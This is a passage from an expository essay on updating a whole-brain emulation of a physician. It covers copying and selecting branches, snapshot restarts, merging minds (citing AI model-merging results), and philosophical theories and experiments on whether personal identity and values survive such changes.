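In a reply published with their chapter, Clark answered that no single neuron thinks either. He argued that what matters is whether a part belongs to a larger system that thinks, and that the right kind of coupling can settle this. This is a good answer to the complaint that a notebook has no thoughts of its own. It is weaker support for the claim that Otto and his notebook form one system, rather than a man and a tool he depends on.

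The two sides would disagree about the physician's database but perhaps not about an exocortex. Text in a database gets its meaning from convention, but a network of emulated neurons that worked like her cortex could satisfy Adams and Aizawa's conditions, even if it ran on a different computer from the rest of her.

Smart and colleagues concluded that their language model and its store probably did not form an extended system. A separate program ran the search and handed over the results, whereas Otto opens his own notebook. The researchers disagree among themselves about how much this matters. On the lead author's view, a module that the physician chose to consult would more plausibly be part of her than one that inserted facts whenever the hospital's software predicted that she needed them.

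If the database is part of the physician's mind, a technician who corrects an entry overnight has edited her beliefs. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

### Training ten copies and keeping one

The hospital could instead let copies of the physician learn in the ordinary way and choose among them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to use such copies for research into teaching. An organisation would make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, teach them by different methods and test them. It would use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the others to free their computers. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs or surgery. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the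 copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might improve it.

Suppose the hospital starts ten branches of the physician from the same snapshot and each studies for two subjective years. At 1,000 times natural speed, this takes about 17.5 hours. The hospital keeps the best branch and stops the other nine. The physician who goes to work remembers two years of study, but not the eighteen subjective years that the other branches lived through in total. Whether the stopped branches have died depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

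The benefit depends on how much the branches differ. If their abilities follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Going from ten branches to a hundred therefore gains about one standard deviation, while the experience that ends with the stopped branches rises from 18 to 198 subjective years. The standard deviation may be small because the branches start out identical. They would stay identical if they had the same lessons and the same simulated noise, so the hospital would have to vary the teaching to make them differ.

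Luck in the final examination further reduces the benefit. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, the winner's true lead over the average will typically be half as large as it looks. The hospital could reduce the waste by stopping eight branches after six months and the weaker of the remaining two at the end. The stopped branches would then have lived only six subjective years in total, but the hospital might have stopped a slow starter who would have become the best doctor.

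A high score can also come with other traits. A branch that stopped calling her daughter to study in the evenings might well score higher. Shulman suggests testing copies thoroughly for motives and loyalties as well as skill, using staged situations and direct observation of the software, but the hospital would first have to decide which traits it wanted.

### Short-lived copies and restored snapshots

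An organisation can restore snapshots of an emulation to get work done as well as to undo mistakes. Human performance varies a great deal with tiredness, boredom and distraction. Shulman imagines saving an emulation at its most productive moment, starting a copy from that snapshot for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. If a task needs special knowledge, the emulation learns it before the organisation takes the snapshot. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

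The physician might wake rested, spend an hour reading about a new drug, and then have her state saved. Ten thousand copies could start from that snapshot and each see one patient, so one hour of reading would serve ten thousand consultations. But no copy would remember another's patients, so each would rely on written notes. Whatever a copy learned from an unusual case would be lost unless someone recorded it and taught it to the physician before the next snapshot.

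Shulman also sees the frequent restarts as protection against value drift, since copies that last an hour have little time to change their minds about anything important. The restarts also prevent them from growing wiser, and the arrangement depends on copies that accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and argues that in an unregulated market such groups would probably outcompete emulations that wanted to go on living.

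Short-lived copies are also common in the economy Hanson imagines. In a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he predicted that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans, and that most of these copies would be "spurs", which last a few hours and then end or retire. Hanson's outline of *The Age of Em* estimates that emulations could afford to store an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. It also estimates that the cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed, so two subjective years would cost about the same whether they took a day or a decade.

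Copying can turn a small advantage into a large one. Sotala and Valpola point out that if the best worker in a field were 0.1 per cent better than the next, and didn't mind being copied, every employer might choose that worker. A reviewer for Econlib (2016) argued that Hanson had missed what this implies about character. Employers would prefer humble workaholics with little personal life, so much of Hanson's detailed picture of emulated society would be wrong. Hanson's forecasts depend on many assumptions about markets, but the reviewer's point depends only on employers being able to choose whom to copy.

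### Why averaging two branches should fail

If one branch of the physician has studied oncology and another cardiology, keeping either one wastes the other's work. The most obvious way to merge them is to average their parameters. Call the parameters in their shared snapshot θ₀, and the changes from the two courses of study δ₁ and δ₂. The average is

θ₀ + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2

so every change that only one branch made is now half as large. In the two-neuron memory used earlier to explain direct edits, suppose the oncology branch has learned to answer (0, 1) to the key (1, 0), while the cardiology branch still gives the old answer, (1, 0). The averaged memory answers (0.5, 0.5), which is neither.

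Real neurons make this worse because they fire only above a threshold. Suppose a signal must reach an output neuron through one of two intermediate neurons, A and B, each of which fires if its input is at least 1. In the oncology branch, the signal reaches A through a connection of strength 1.2 and doesn't reach B. In the cardiology branch, it's the other way round. Averaging the branches gives both connections a strength of 0.6, so neither A nor B fires and the signal is lost, even though it reached the output neuron in both branches.

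Engineers could add the two changes in full instead of averaging them, which gives θ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂. In the threshold example, the signal would get through by both routes, perhaps too strongly. In the two-neuron memory, adding the changes preserves what both branches learned if their keys are at right angles, but the changes interfere if the keys overlap. Oncology and cardiology overlap considerably, since some cancer drugs damage the heart.

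Merging has worked better in AI than these examples suggest. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the same data in different orders, then averaged the results. The average could be useless if they split the network at the very start of training, but it worked about as well as either copy if they split it a little later. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged image-recognition models that they had trained further from the same starting model, and the result was more accurate than the best of them. By 2025 developers were using the method in commercial products. Cohere, for example, built its Command A language model partly by training separate versions for areas such as code and mathematics and merging their parameters. Like grafting, each of these mergers relied on versions with a common origin.

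The physician's branches have a common origin too, so merging them an hour after they separated might work. After two years, one branch would have connections that the other never had, and each branch's later learning would have built on its own earlier changes. No experiment shows how soon after separation merging would fail. The AI results are also no guide to merging personal memories, because the models had skills to combine but no memories of living through their training.

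### Joining two minds through new connections

Sotala and Valpola proposed joining two brains while both are running, instead of combining their parameters. When surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of a patient's brain, each half seems to have its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola reasoned that adding enough fibres between two separate brains might therefore produce one mind with access to what both knew. If engineers later removed the connections, each brain would keep only as much of the other's knowledge as had passed into it while they were joined.

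They thought that an exocortex between the brains could allow several trains of thought to continue at once and share a single memory. They also described a more limited version, in which one mind receives another's memories but keeps its own way of thinking.

Two branches of the physician should be easier to merge than two strangers, because most of their neurons still represent the same things. But the merged mind would need the hardware for two brains, about 172 billion neurons, unless one brain gradually took over the other's memories. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether the merged mind would be sane, whether the two minds could safely separate again, and whether knowledge could pass between them without values and goals passing too. A doctor would also bring her patients' secrets into the merged mind.

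Letting one branch teach the other would be more cautious. The cardiology branch could study cases that the oncology branch had recorded, or engineers could retrain her to match the oncology branch's answers. Teaching takes more subjective time, and retraining has the side effects described earlier, but neither requires combining two brains.

### Two memories of one afternoon

Suppose the oncology branch spent Tuesday afternoon with a dying patient while the cardiology branch practised placing a stent. After a merger, the physician remembers being in both places for the whole afternoon. Both memories are true, but everything she has learned about herself suggests that one must be false. She could get used to this if each memory were labelled with its branch, much as people remember which house they lived in at the time. Brains don't add such labels automatically, so the engineers would have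 to add them, or she would have to infer the branch from details such as who else was in the room.

Merging is harder if the branches disagree about a single event. Suppose both attended the same online meeting, but one remembers the chair approving a higher dose of a drug and the other remembers the chair refusing. Adding their parameter changes might leave her with a blend that matches neither memory, such as a vague impression that the chair approved a smaller increase. If engineers had instead joined the branches by new connections, biased competition suggests that she would recall one version each time she thought about the meeting, but which one might depend on what had reminded her of it. She could feel confident prescribing the higher dose in the morning and equally confident refusing it in the afternoon.

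If only one branch trusted the chair after the meeting, a recording would show what he decided but not what she should now think of him.

### The routes compared

The table assumes an emulation that runs at 1,000 times natural speed. The risks are rough judgments because nobody has tried any of these methods on an emulation.

| Route | Clock time | Subjective time spent | Risk of side effects | Reversibility |
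|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by experience | About 30 hours for a residency | About three and a half years | Low for old memories; isolation may be harmful | Only by restoring a snapshot |
| Direct edit | Seconds to write, but unknown time to locate the belief | None for her; some for any test branches | Moderate, and rises with repeated edits | Engineers can restore the old values, but later memories may depend on the edit |
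| Retraining | Unknown | Possibly thousands of repeated questions | High, because any connection may change | Only by restoring a snapshot |
| Searchable store | Minutes to attach | Time spent on each search | Low, but false beliefs remain | Easy to disconnect |
| Joined network | About nine hours if she needs a year to adapt | Days to years | Moderate | Harder as she comes to rely on it |
| Copy, train and select | About 18 hours | 20 years across ten branches, of which she remembers two | Low for old memories; may select unwanted traits | The original snapshot remains |
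| Merging by new connections | About nine hours if it takes a year | Days to years for each branch | High | Both snapshots remain, but the merged mind may be impossible to separate |

Restoring a snapshot would undo an update made by any of these routes, but it would also erase everything the emulation had experienced since the snapshot was taken. If the hospital found a fault after ten years, the physician would lose ten years of her life, and she might reasonably prefer to keep the fault.

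## Whether the updated emulation is the same person

Two questions about the physician's identity are easy to confuse. One is whether the emulation is the woman whose brain the technicians scanned, and the other is whether the running emulation survives its own updates. Someone might think that the woman died in the scanner and that a new person with her memories woke up in the hospital's computer, but they would still have to decide whether that new person could survive retraining.

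### From the brain to the computer

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a man called Dave whose brain is scanned without harm. An emulation, DigiDave, starts running while the biological Dave goes home. Most people would think the man at home is Dave and DigiDave has no claim to his house or his friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. One answer is that Dave is whoever continues him most closely, but then DigiDave's identity depends on what happens to a brain in another room. Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive the procedure, but is unsure enough to hesitate before undergoing it.

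Opinion is also divided among people with a practical interest in the answer. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. Respondents said whether they expected the best possible emulation to count as revival for themselves, or for someone they knew who had signed up. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would, three leaned that way, one was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not. The sample is small, and people who choose this work are probably more hopeful than most.

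McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. About 40% regarded this as death and 35% as survival.

One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be distressed to learn what it was. The physician's opinion on waking is therefore evidence of little more than what she believed before the scan.

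### Connections from one day to the next

Many people who think an emulation could be the original person rely on a psychological theory of identity. In the seventeenth century John Locke proposed that memory makes someone the same person over time. Thomas Reid answered with the story of an old general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. On Locke's theory the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general isn't the boy, which is impossible.

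In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit repaired the theory with two definitions. Psychological connectedness consists of direct connections between a person at two times, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a belief, desire or trait that persists. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it is strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general has few direct connections to the boy, but a chain of ordinary days joins them, so they are the same person.

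For an emulation, the day in this definition has to be a subjective day. At 1,000 times natural speed, a clock day contains almost three years of experience, and anyone would lose many connections over three years. By the same reasoning, the physician lost no connections during her thirty years in storage, and she remembers her last working day as clearly as anyone else remembers yesterday.

Suppose the hospital edits her knowledge once a month, and each edit preserves 90% of her direct connections to her past. Ignoring ordinary forgetting, the share of her original connections that remains after n edits is 0.9ⁿ, which is 53% after six edits and 48% after seven. If an ordinary day preserves nearly all of a person's connections, then after seven edits she is no longer strongly connected to the woman who woke up in the hospital. But each edit preserved far more than half of her connections,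 so the chain of strong connections is unbroken. After 44 edits, less than four years later, under 1% of the original connections would remain and she would still count as the same person.

The calculation assumes that each edit destroys a random tenth of what is left. If the monthly corrections all affected the same tenth of her mind, such as her knowledge of drugs, her connectedness would never fall below 90%. If each destroyed a different tenth of the original, half would be gone after five edits and everything after ten. Nobody knows how to count the connections. A belief about digoxin and her love for her daughter surely don't count equally, and in experiments people treat changes in moral character as a greater threat to identity than memory loss.

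Under Parfit's threshold, the pace of the edits also matters. If engineers did the damage of all seven edits in one night, only 48% of her connections would survive from one day to the next, and the chain would break. On this theory, the single large batch of corrections favoured by the evidence from language models could be more dangerous than a series of small ones, unless the batch really did less damage.

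It seems strange that speed alone could decide whether someone survives. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) argues that if two ways of replacing a brain produce physically identical results, the person survives both or neither. The same argument would apply to edits if engineers could reach exactly the same parameters slowly or quickly. A defender of the threshold could reply that on the slow route someone lived through each stage and acted on the previous month's plans. Parfit did not mean the threshold to be exact, since he thought nobody could plausibly define precisely how much connectedness was enough.

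### The combined spectrum

The example of seven edits shows how someone could change almost completely without a break in continuity. Parfit's combined spectrum raises the further possibility that the question of whether she has survived sometimes has no answer.

Parfit built the combined spectrum from two simpler series of imaginary operations. In the psychological spectrum, which he adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a surgeon changes more and more of a person's memories and traits but keeps the same brain. In the physical spectrum, the surgeon replaces more and more of the person's cells with exact duplicates, so the mind stays the same. Someone could insist that the person survives every case in either series, because the body remains in the first and the mind in the second. The combined spectrum removes both reasons, because the surgeon changes body and mind together, 1%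 in the first case, 2% in the next, and so on until the result is a replica of Greta Garbo. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Parfit thought it could not be clearer that this last person would not be him.

A person survives a 1% change to his cells and memories but not a 100% change, yet it is hard to believe that a few extra cells and memories make the difference at some exact point in between. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases we could know everything that had happened and there could still be no true answer to whether the person survived. Williams had held that such questions must have answers. In notes on the argument, a Pomona College lecturer admits to being stumped by Parfit's reasoning but unable to imagine an indeterminate case.

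A combined spectrum would run from the physician to the young doctor who already knows current medicine. Engineers would change the physician's parameters and replace her computers together, a hundredth at a time. Averaging the two women's parameters would probably not produce a working mind, so the engineers would have to train each intermediate mind separately. If no coherent mind were possible halfway, the gap would be a natural place to say that one person had ended, though its edges would probably be blurred too.

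The spectrum also creates a difficulty for psychological continuity. Parfit's cases are alternatives, but the hospital could take the physician through them in order, one each day. Each day she would keep about 99% of the previous day's mind, so a chain of psychological continuity would connect her to someone who remembers the young doctor's childhood and not the physician's. The theory would then imply that this person is the physician, unless the way the changes were made breaks the chain.

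### The right kind of cause

Under Parfit's full definition, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with the earlier person. His narrow version requires the normal cause, the wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause.

An emulation fails the narrow version of Parfit's psychological criterion even before anyone edits it, because the normal cause of a person's memories includes the continued existence of their brain. If we adapted the criterion to treat the emulation's own plasticity as the normal cause, the emulation could learn by studying and remain the same person. Parfit notes that, on the narrow version, character isn't continuous if "direct tampering with the brain" produces radical and unwanted changes. A requested correction about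 hormone therapy is neither radical nor unwanted, so it would probably pass. But whether the emulation survived a larger edit would then depend partly on whether she had wanted it, and the emulation that exists afterwards may disagree with the earlier one about whether the edit was wanted.

Parfit preferred the wider versions. He compared them to an artificial eye that sends normal signals down the optic nerve. Even if we refused to call the result seeing, it would be just as good. By this standard, an edit should be judged by whether it reliably preserves the connections it was not supposed to change. The new belief about hormone therapy does not itself connect her to her past, since nothing in her earlier life produced it.

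The condition becomes more demanding when engineers repair a memory. Suppose an edit accidentally erases the physician's memory of the night she missed a case of meningitis. The engineers could copy the lost connections from an old snapshot or write a new memory from the hospital's case notes. The two memories might feel the same to her, but only the one copied from the snapshot preserves a trace that the experience left in her.

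In a similar example from Parfit, a climber is knocked unconscious in a fall and later hears from a companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember the shout. This apparent memory is accurate but comes from the companion's report, so it isn't a real memory. The memory written from case notes has the same defect, so only the widest version of the psychological criterion would count it as a connection to her past.

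### An installed memory of medical school

The hospital might decide that the physician would learn faster with memories of a modern medical education. If engineers gave her those memories, the memories might connect her to someone's past, but it isn't obvious whose.

In 1970 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the idea of quasi-memory, partly to answer an old objection to Locke. The objection is that we can remember only our own experiences, so defining identity by memory seems circular. A quasi-memory can be of someone else's experience. In Parfit's version, someone has an accurate quasi-memory if they seem to remember an experience, someone had it, and the experience caused the apparent memory in the right kind of way. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of our own experiences.

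Parfit imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she seems to remember being in Venice and seeing lightning strike a bell tower and the funnel of a tugboat. Paul confirms that he saw this and has kept a newspaper report of it. Jane should conclude that she is remembering Paul's experience from the inside. To do so, she has to know roughly where the memory came from, though some memories would identify their owner, such as one of seeing Paul's face in the mirror while shaving.

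If engineers copied the young doctor's memories of medical school into the physician, she would have quasi-memories of the young doctor's past. If they copied the memories from a branch of the physician that had really gone through the training, she would have quasi-memories of that branch's past. If they invented a course that nobody had attended, she could still learn accurate pharmacology from it, but she would have no quasi-memories because the course would not connect her to anyone's past.

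Copying the young doctor's memories wouldn't turn the physician into the young doctor. Under Parfit's theory, a few quasi-memories aren't enough for identity, which requires overlapping chains of many. The physician would have four years of medical school from the young doctor and seventy years of her own life, so her own past would probably remain dominant. But if the engineers copied enough, she could be strongly connected to two people at once, and it would be unclear under the theory which of them she was.

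The philosopher Marya Schechtman doubted that memories could move easily between people, because much of what a memory means to someone depends on the rest of their life. In one lecture, the young doctor recognises the professor as an old family friend and feels proud when he praises her answer. If the physician received this memory, she would see a stranger and perhaps feel a pride she couldn't explain. Either the memory changes when it reaches her, or the engineers must copy much more of the young doctor along with it. This problem seems serious for personal memories but smaller for knowledge such as a diagram of the kidney.

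### Rival views and three updates

Three updates help distinguish the competing theories. In the correction, engineers replace the physician's belief about hormone therapy. In the overhaul, a night of retraining removes most of her personal memories and changes her temperament, while the same computers keep running her. In the move, engineers copy her unchanged parameters and activity to new computers and erase the old ones, as they might when a trained branch takes over her job.

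In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Olson argues that people are animals. An animal can replace all its matter over time, as our bodies largely do, but not all at once. On this view, a person can't be sent by telegraph any more than a dog can, because transmitting information about a thing doesn't move it.

An emulation isn't an animal, so animalism doesn't apply to it directly, but we could require the same material continuity of its computers. The physician would then survive the overhaul, even if engineers erased her whole past. But she would cease to exist if a data centre moved her program to cooler machines overnight, and nobody would notice. This seems to get her interests backwards. An animalist can reply that what a thing is and what it cares about are separate questions.

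Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) challenges the view that identity requires material continuity with a story in which aliens replace everyone's body with an exact copy each night. If we discovered this, he thinks, we would go on raising our children and using our driving licences rather than decide that we had been born that morning. He is probably right about how people would behave, but they could still be wrong about their identity.

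Walker's own theory distinguishes types from tokens. Every printed copy of *Hamlet* is a token of a single type, the play. He proposes that people also have both type and token identity, and that uploading destroys the token but preserves the type. In one of his examples, a person is about to have a stroke that will damage their memory and intelligence, and must choose whether the damaged body or a healthy replica will survive. Most of the people he asked preferred the replica. If the overhaul were an accident, the same reasoning would favour restoring the physician from a snapshot over keeping the damaged version.

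The distinction is less helpful for deliberate changes. Two early printings of *Hamlet* differ by hundreds of lines, and we still call both *Hamlet*, so a type can tolerate some revision, but we can't tell from the distinction how much. Walker counts the chance to add memory and processing power among the main attractions of uploading, but enough of these additions might leave nothing of the type that uploading was supposed to save.

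The philosopher Susan Schneider raises this problem for supporters of enhancement, many of whom think that a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking. Schneider calls this view, patternism, an updated version of the psychological continuity theory, as Bamford and Danaher (2017) report in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*. If the physician is her pattern, a large enough improvement would replace her with someone cleverer. A patternist has to say that a person survives ordinary learning but not complete replacement, and has to draw a line between the two that isn't arbitrary. Olson objects that a pattern, strictly speaking, can't change at all, so a physician who was literally a pattern could never learn anything. If we rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square hasn't become round.

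Schneider is also sceptical that a person could move from a brain to a computer. She and Joseph Corabi argued that the person would have to jump from one to the other without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that replacing neurons one at a time also makes each neuron's work jump, by perhaps 10 to 100 microns. These jumps add up to hundreds of kilometres over a whole brain, so they argue that anyone who accepts gradual replacement can't object to a jump of a few metres across a room. Wiley and Koene think that minds have no location.

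Schechtman's own theory, set out in 1996, is that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as a continuing story. The story must fit the basic facts, and they must be able to explain its parts when asked. The physician can include the correction in her story if the hospital tells her that engineers changed one of her beliefs. If nobody tells her, she may invent a reason for the change, which would make her story slightly false. The overhaul is more dangerous because she may no longer recognise the earlier life as hers. One weakness of this view for an emulation is that engineers could also edit her acceptance of the story, so they might have installed her sense of being the same person.

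Bamford and Danaher argue that identity is largely a social construct, sustained by relationships and shared beliefs, and compare an upload's position to that of a reincarnated Dalai Lama. The physician's colleagues and daughter would almost certainly treat her as the same woman after the correction, and they might also do so after the overhaul if she hid it well. One of the two authors thinks there is no objective truth about identity beyond what people believe, while the other thinks this view may miss something important.

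In a 1970 paper, Williams asked readers to imagine someone who says he will torture them tomorrow, after erasing all their memories and giving them another person's. Williams thought that neither change would be a reason to stop being afraid. If the hospital told the physician that the emulation would suffer terrible pain after the overhaul, she would probably dread it, which suggests that she expects to be there. But Williams's victim keeps the same body throughout. If the hospital planned to run the overhauled mind on new computers, or on ten sets of them, it would be much less clear what she should fear.

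| View | Correction | Overhaul | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, with any reliable cause | Survives | The chain breaks if she loses more than half her connections in a day | Survives |
| Material continuity of the computers | Survives | Survives | Does not survive |
| Types and tokens | Same token; almost certainly the same type | Same token; perhaps a new type | New token; same type |
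| Patternism | Almost certainly survives | No agreed limit | Survives, though Schneider doubts it |
| Narrative | Survives, most securely if she knows about the edit | Depends on whether her old life still makes sense as hers | Survives |
| Fear of future pain | Survives | Survives | Unclear |

She survives the correction on all these views, so their disagreements need not stop the hospital from making small repairs. The views conflict over the overhaul and the move, and no update that required both would count as survival on all of them.

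### Branches and restored snapshots

Olson imagines that two societies hold the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants only a replica, because it thinks he has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract visitors. But the Austrians could do nothing differently from the British. The hospital is in the same position when it restarts the physician from a snapshot. Its staff may say they are bringing her back or making someone new, but the procedure is the same.

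Suppose the hospital stops the emulated physician on Friday and starts two branches from her final state on Monday. Each is equally continuous with her. She can't be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two people. Parfit's definition avoids this by requiring that nobody else is also continuous with the earlier person. On this definition, both branches are new people and the physician ceased to exist, although she would have survived if the hospital had started only one.

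Olson calls this kind of rule arbitrary, because the second procedure has no effect on the first. The rule also has the alarming consequence that if a technician in another city started a backup by mistake while the physician was talking to a patient, the physician would cease to exist mid-sentence and a new person would finish it. If we say instead that she survives as whichever version keeps running on the old computers, we make her survival depend on material continuity, which defenders of uploading had said was unnecessary.

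Wiley and Koene recommend branching identity instead, a view Michael Cerullo has also defended. They think a mind can split into several descendants, each with an equal claim to continue the original. The technician's mistake would then harm nobody's identity, and both of Monday's physicians could rightly say they had worked at the hospital on Friday. But "the same person as" would no longer work like ordinary identity, since both branches continue the physician but are not the same person as each other. Wiley and Koene make this easier to accept by separating identity from survival. A man of eighty may share nothing psychologically with the child he was, yet nobody thinks the child died.

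Critics object that the stream of consciousness stays in the original, so a copy must start a new one. An article from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argues that the stream branches. After surgeons disconnect the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient may write a different answer with each hand when asked what they see, which is some evidence that consciousness can divide.

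Parfit extends this with an imaginary physics exam, in which he divides his mind for ten minutes to try two calculations and then reunites it. Afterwards he remembers doing both, and remembers being unaware of each while doing the other. He finds it hard to believe that the exam involved three people, two of whom lived for ten minutes. This is a good argument against treating every brief branch as a new person, at least if the branches later merge, but it is less persuasive for branches that spend two years apart and never reunite.

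Parfit answers the branching problem by arguing that identity isn't what matters. He accepts that neither of two equal successors is strictly the original person, but he denies that this is as bad as death. The physician's relation to each branch on Monday contains everything that ordinary survival would have contained, and the existence of the other branch takes nothing away from it. She has reason to care instead about connectedness and continuity, which she can have with two people. On this view, she should also care about how much of her an edit preserves, and she has no special reason to worry about which side of a threshold it falls on.

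Kent (2019) warns in *Replication Ethics* that a future science of consciousness might discover a new fact that matters to personal identity, which could even imply that a person has only one true successor. Kent compares this to fatherhood. Before the discovery of genetics, when a child's mother had had more than one partner, people might reasonably have said that being the father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. DNA later supplied a further fact that many people now think important. Nobody can yet say what the equivalent fact about identity would be, so the possibility gives the physician little to act on.

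### Whether ending a branch is death

McKenzie and colleagues report that people who favour emulation disagree about this. Some think every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending it is death. Others think identity consists mainly in memories, so making and deleting branches may be permissible as long as the memories persist.

The ten branches of the physician studied for two subjective years, and the hospital kept only one. If each branch was a distinct person, the hospital killed nine people. If memories are what matter, the nine still lost two years each, because nobody merged what they had learned into the survivor. On Parfit's view, the loss is a matter of degree, since each stopped branch shared everything before the split with a physician who is still alive and lost only what came after.

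Ending a branch after an hour resembles what happens to patients sedated with midazolam, who can talk during a procedure and remember nothing of it later. We don't think that the person who talked has died. The physician who outlives a one-hour branch has the same psychological relation to it as the later patient has to the person who talked. But the patient's brain carries on after the procedure, while nothing carries on from the branch's last moment, so anyone who thinks survival requires material continuity will reject the comparison.

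The comparison is also much less comforting after two years. By then the branch may have made a friend, changed her mind about religion and begun a research project. She would probably not be consoled to hear that another physician, who had never met the friend, would live on. Her recent intentions, which Parfit counts as connections, would never be carried out.

At the other extreme, two branches could run identically, with the same lessons and the same simulated noise. If one were stopped, the other would still have all its memories and plans. Kent asks whether running the same life many times is worth many times as much as running it once, or no more. If the repetition adds nothing, the hospital could stop the duplicate without loss. If the two were running at high speed, the hospital would have to stop one almost as soon as their lessons began to differ.

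## Whether values and character survive an update

Under almost every theory of identity, the physician could survive an update and still care about different things afterwards. Suppose she used to sit with dying patients after her shift ended, but goes home on time once engineers have retrained her on current medicine. Her memories are intact, the same computers are running her and nobody has started a second branch. Parfit's theory would count the change as a few lost connections among a great many, so she would still be the same woman, though a little less kind.

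An emulated person might mind a change in her values more than some updates she would not survive. Suppose she had to choose between two outcomes before the update. In one, she survives but no longer loves her daughter. In the other, she is replaced by a successor who has all her memories and loves the daughter as she does. Many parents would find the first at least as bad as the second. Much of what people want from their future is for someone to look after the people and projects they care about, and a survivor with different values may not do so.

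Mistakes in values are also harder to correct than mistakes in knowledge. If an edit gives the physician a false belief about a drug, she still wants to know the truth, and a patient's reaction may reveal the error. But an edit that makes her indifferent to patients' fear removes her motive to look for the fault.

### Which changes seem to alter a person

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five online experiments with Americans to find out which parts of the mind people treat as most essential to who someone is. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Depending on the version, he wakes up unchanged, unable to recognise objects, without his memories, without any desires or without a moral conscience. Readers rated how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 to 7. The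 average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Only in the last version did readers, on average, lean towards saying that he was no longer Jim.

In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated the resulting person from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would affect the friend's "true self".

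| Type of trait | Removed by a pill | Changed over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Basic cognition | Not measured | 38% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

Among individual traits, losing the ability to play the piano scored about 30%, no longer wanting to be a doctor 36%, and losing empathy for people who suffer 64%. Losing traumatic memories scored 66%, so some memories matter too. People would probably think the physician had changed very little if an update altered her knowledge of pharmacology, but a great deal if it accidentally erased her memory of the night she missed a case of meningitis. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories matter to these judgments mainly through their connection with a person's relationships and moral life.

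People who had watched a relative change gave similar answers. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 volunteers from online support groups, most of them patients' husbands or wives. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally. But when relatives rated from 1 to 5 how far the patient was still the same person underneath, the average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

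The researchers then estimated how much each symptom contributed with the others held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived change of identity. Trouble with language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

The result for memory is less secure than it sounds. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in a group of 114 but could reflect a real effect. The same relatives rated both the patient's morals and identity, and a woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger may judge his honesty more harshly. The patients themselves did not answer. In their earlier paper, Strohminger and Nichols had suggested that losing memories might matter more to the person who loses them than to friends.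 An update might leave the physician feeling lost even if her daughter found her unchanged.

### Debts after a change of mind

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many of these experiments confuse identity with similarity. Someone may say that a friend is a different person since his accident while still believing that he is the same individual. Urminsky and Bartels give the example of a man who says that he lost his grandmother long ago and that he visited her today, and who sees no contradiction.

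De Freitas and colleagues (2018) replied that the simplest reading of the evidence is that people believe moral goodness defines a person: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." Later experiments with 2,446 people favoured the critics. The researchers first used objects to illustrate the two meanings of "same", then asked which one applied to a person who had changed. The results showed that the earlier findings were mostly about similarity. Most participants did think identity had changed when a person's whole brain was replaced with someone else's, though a substantial minority denied even that.

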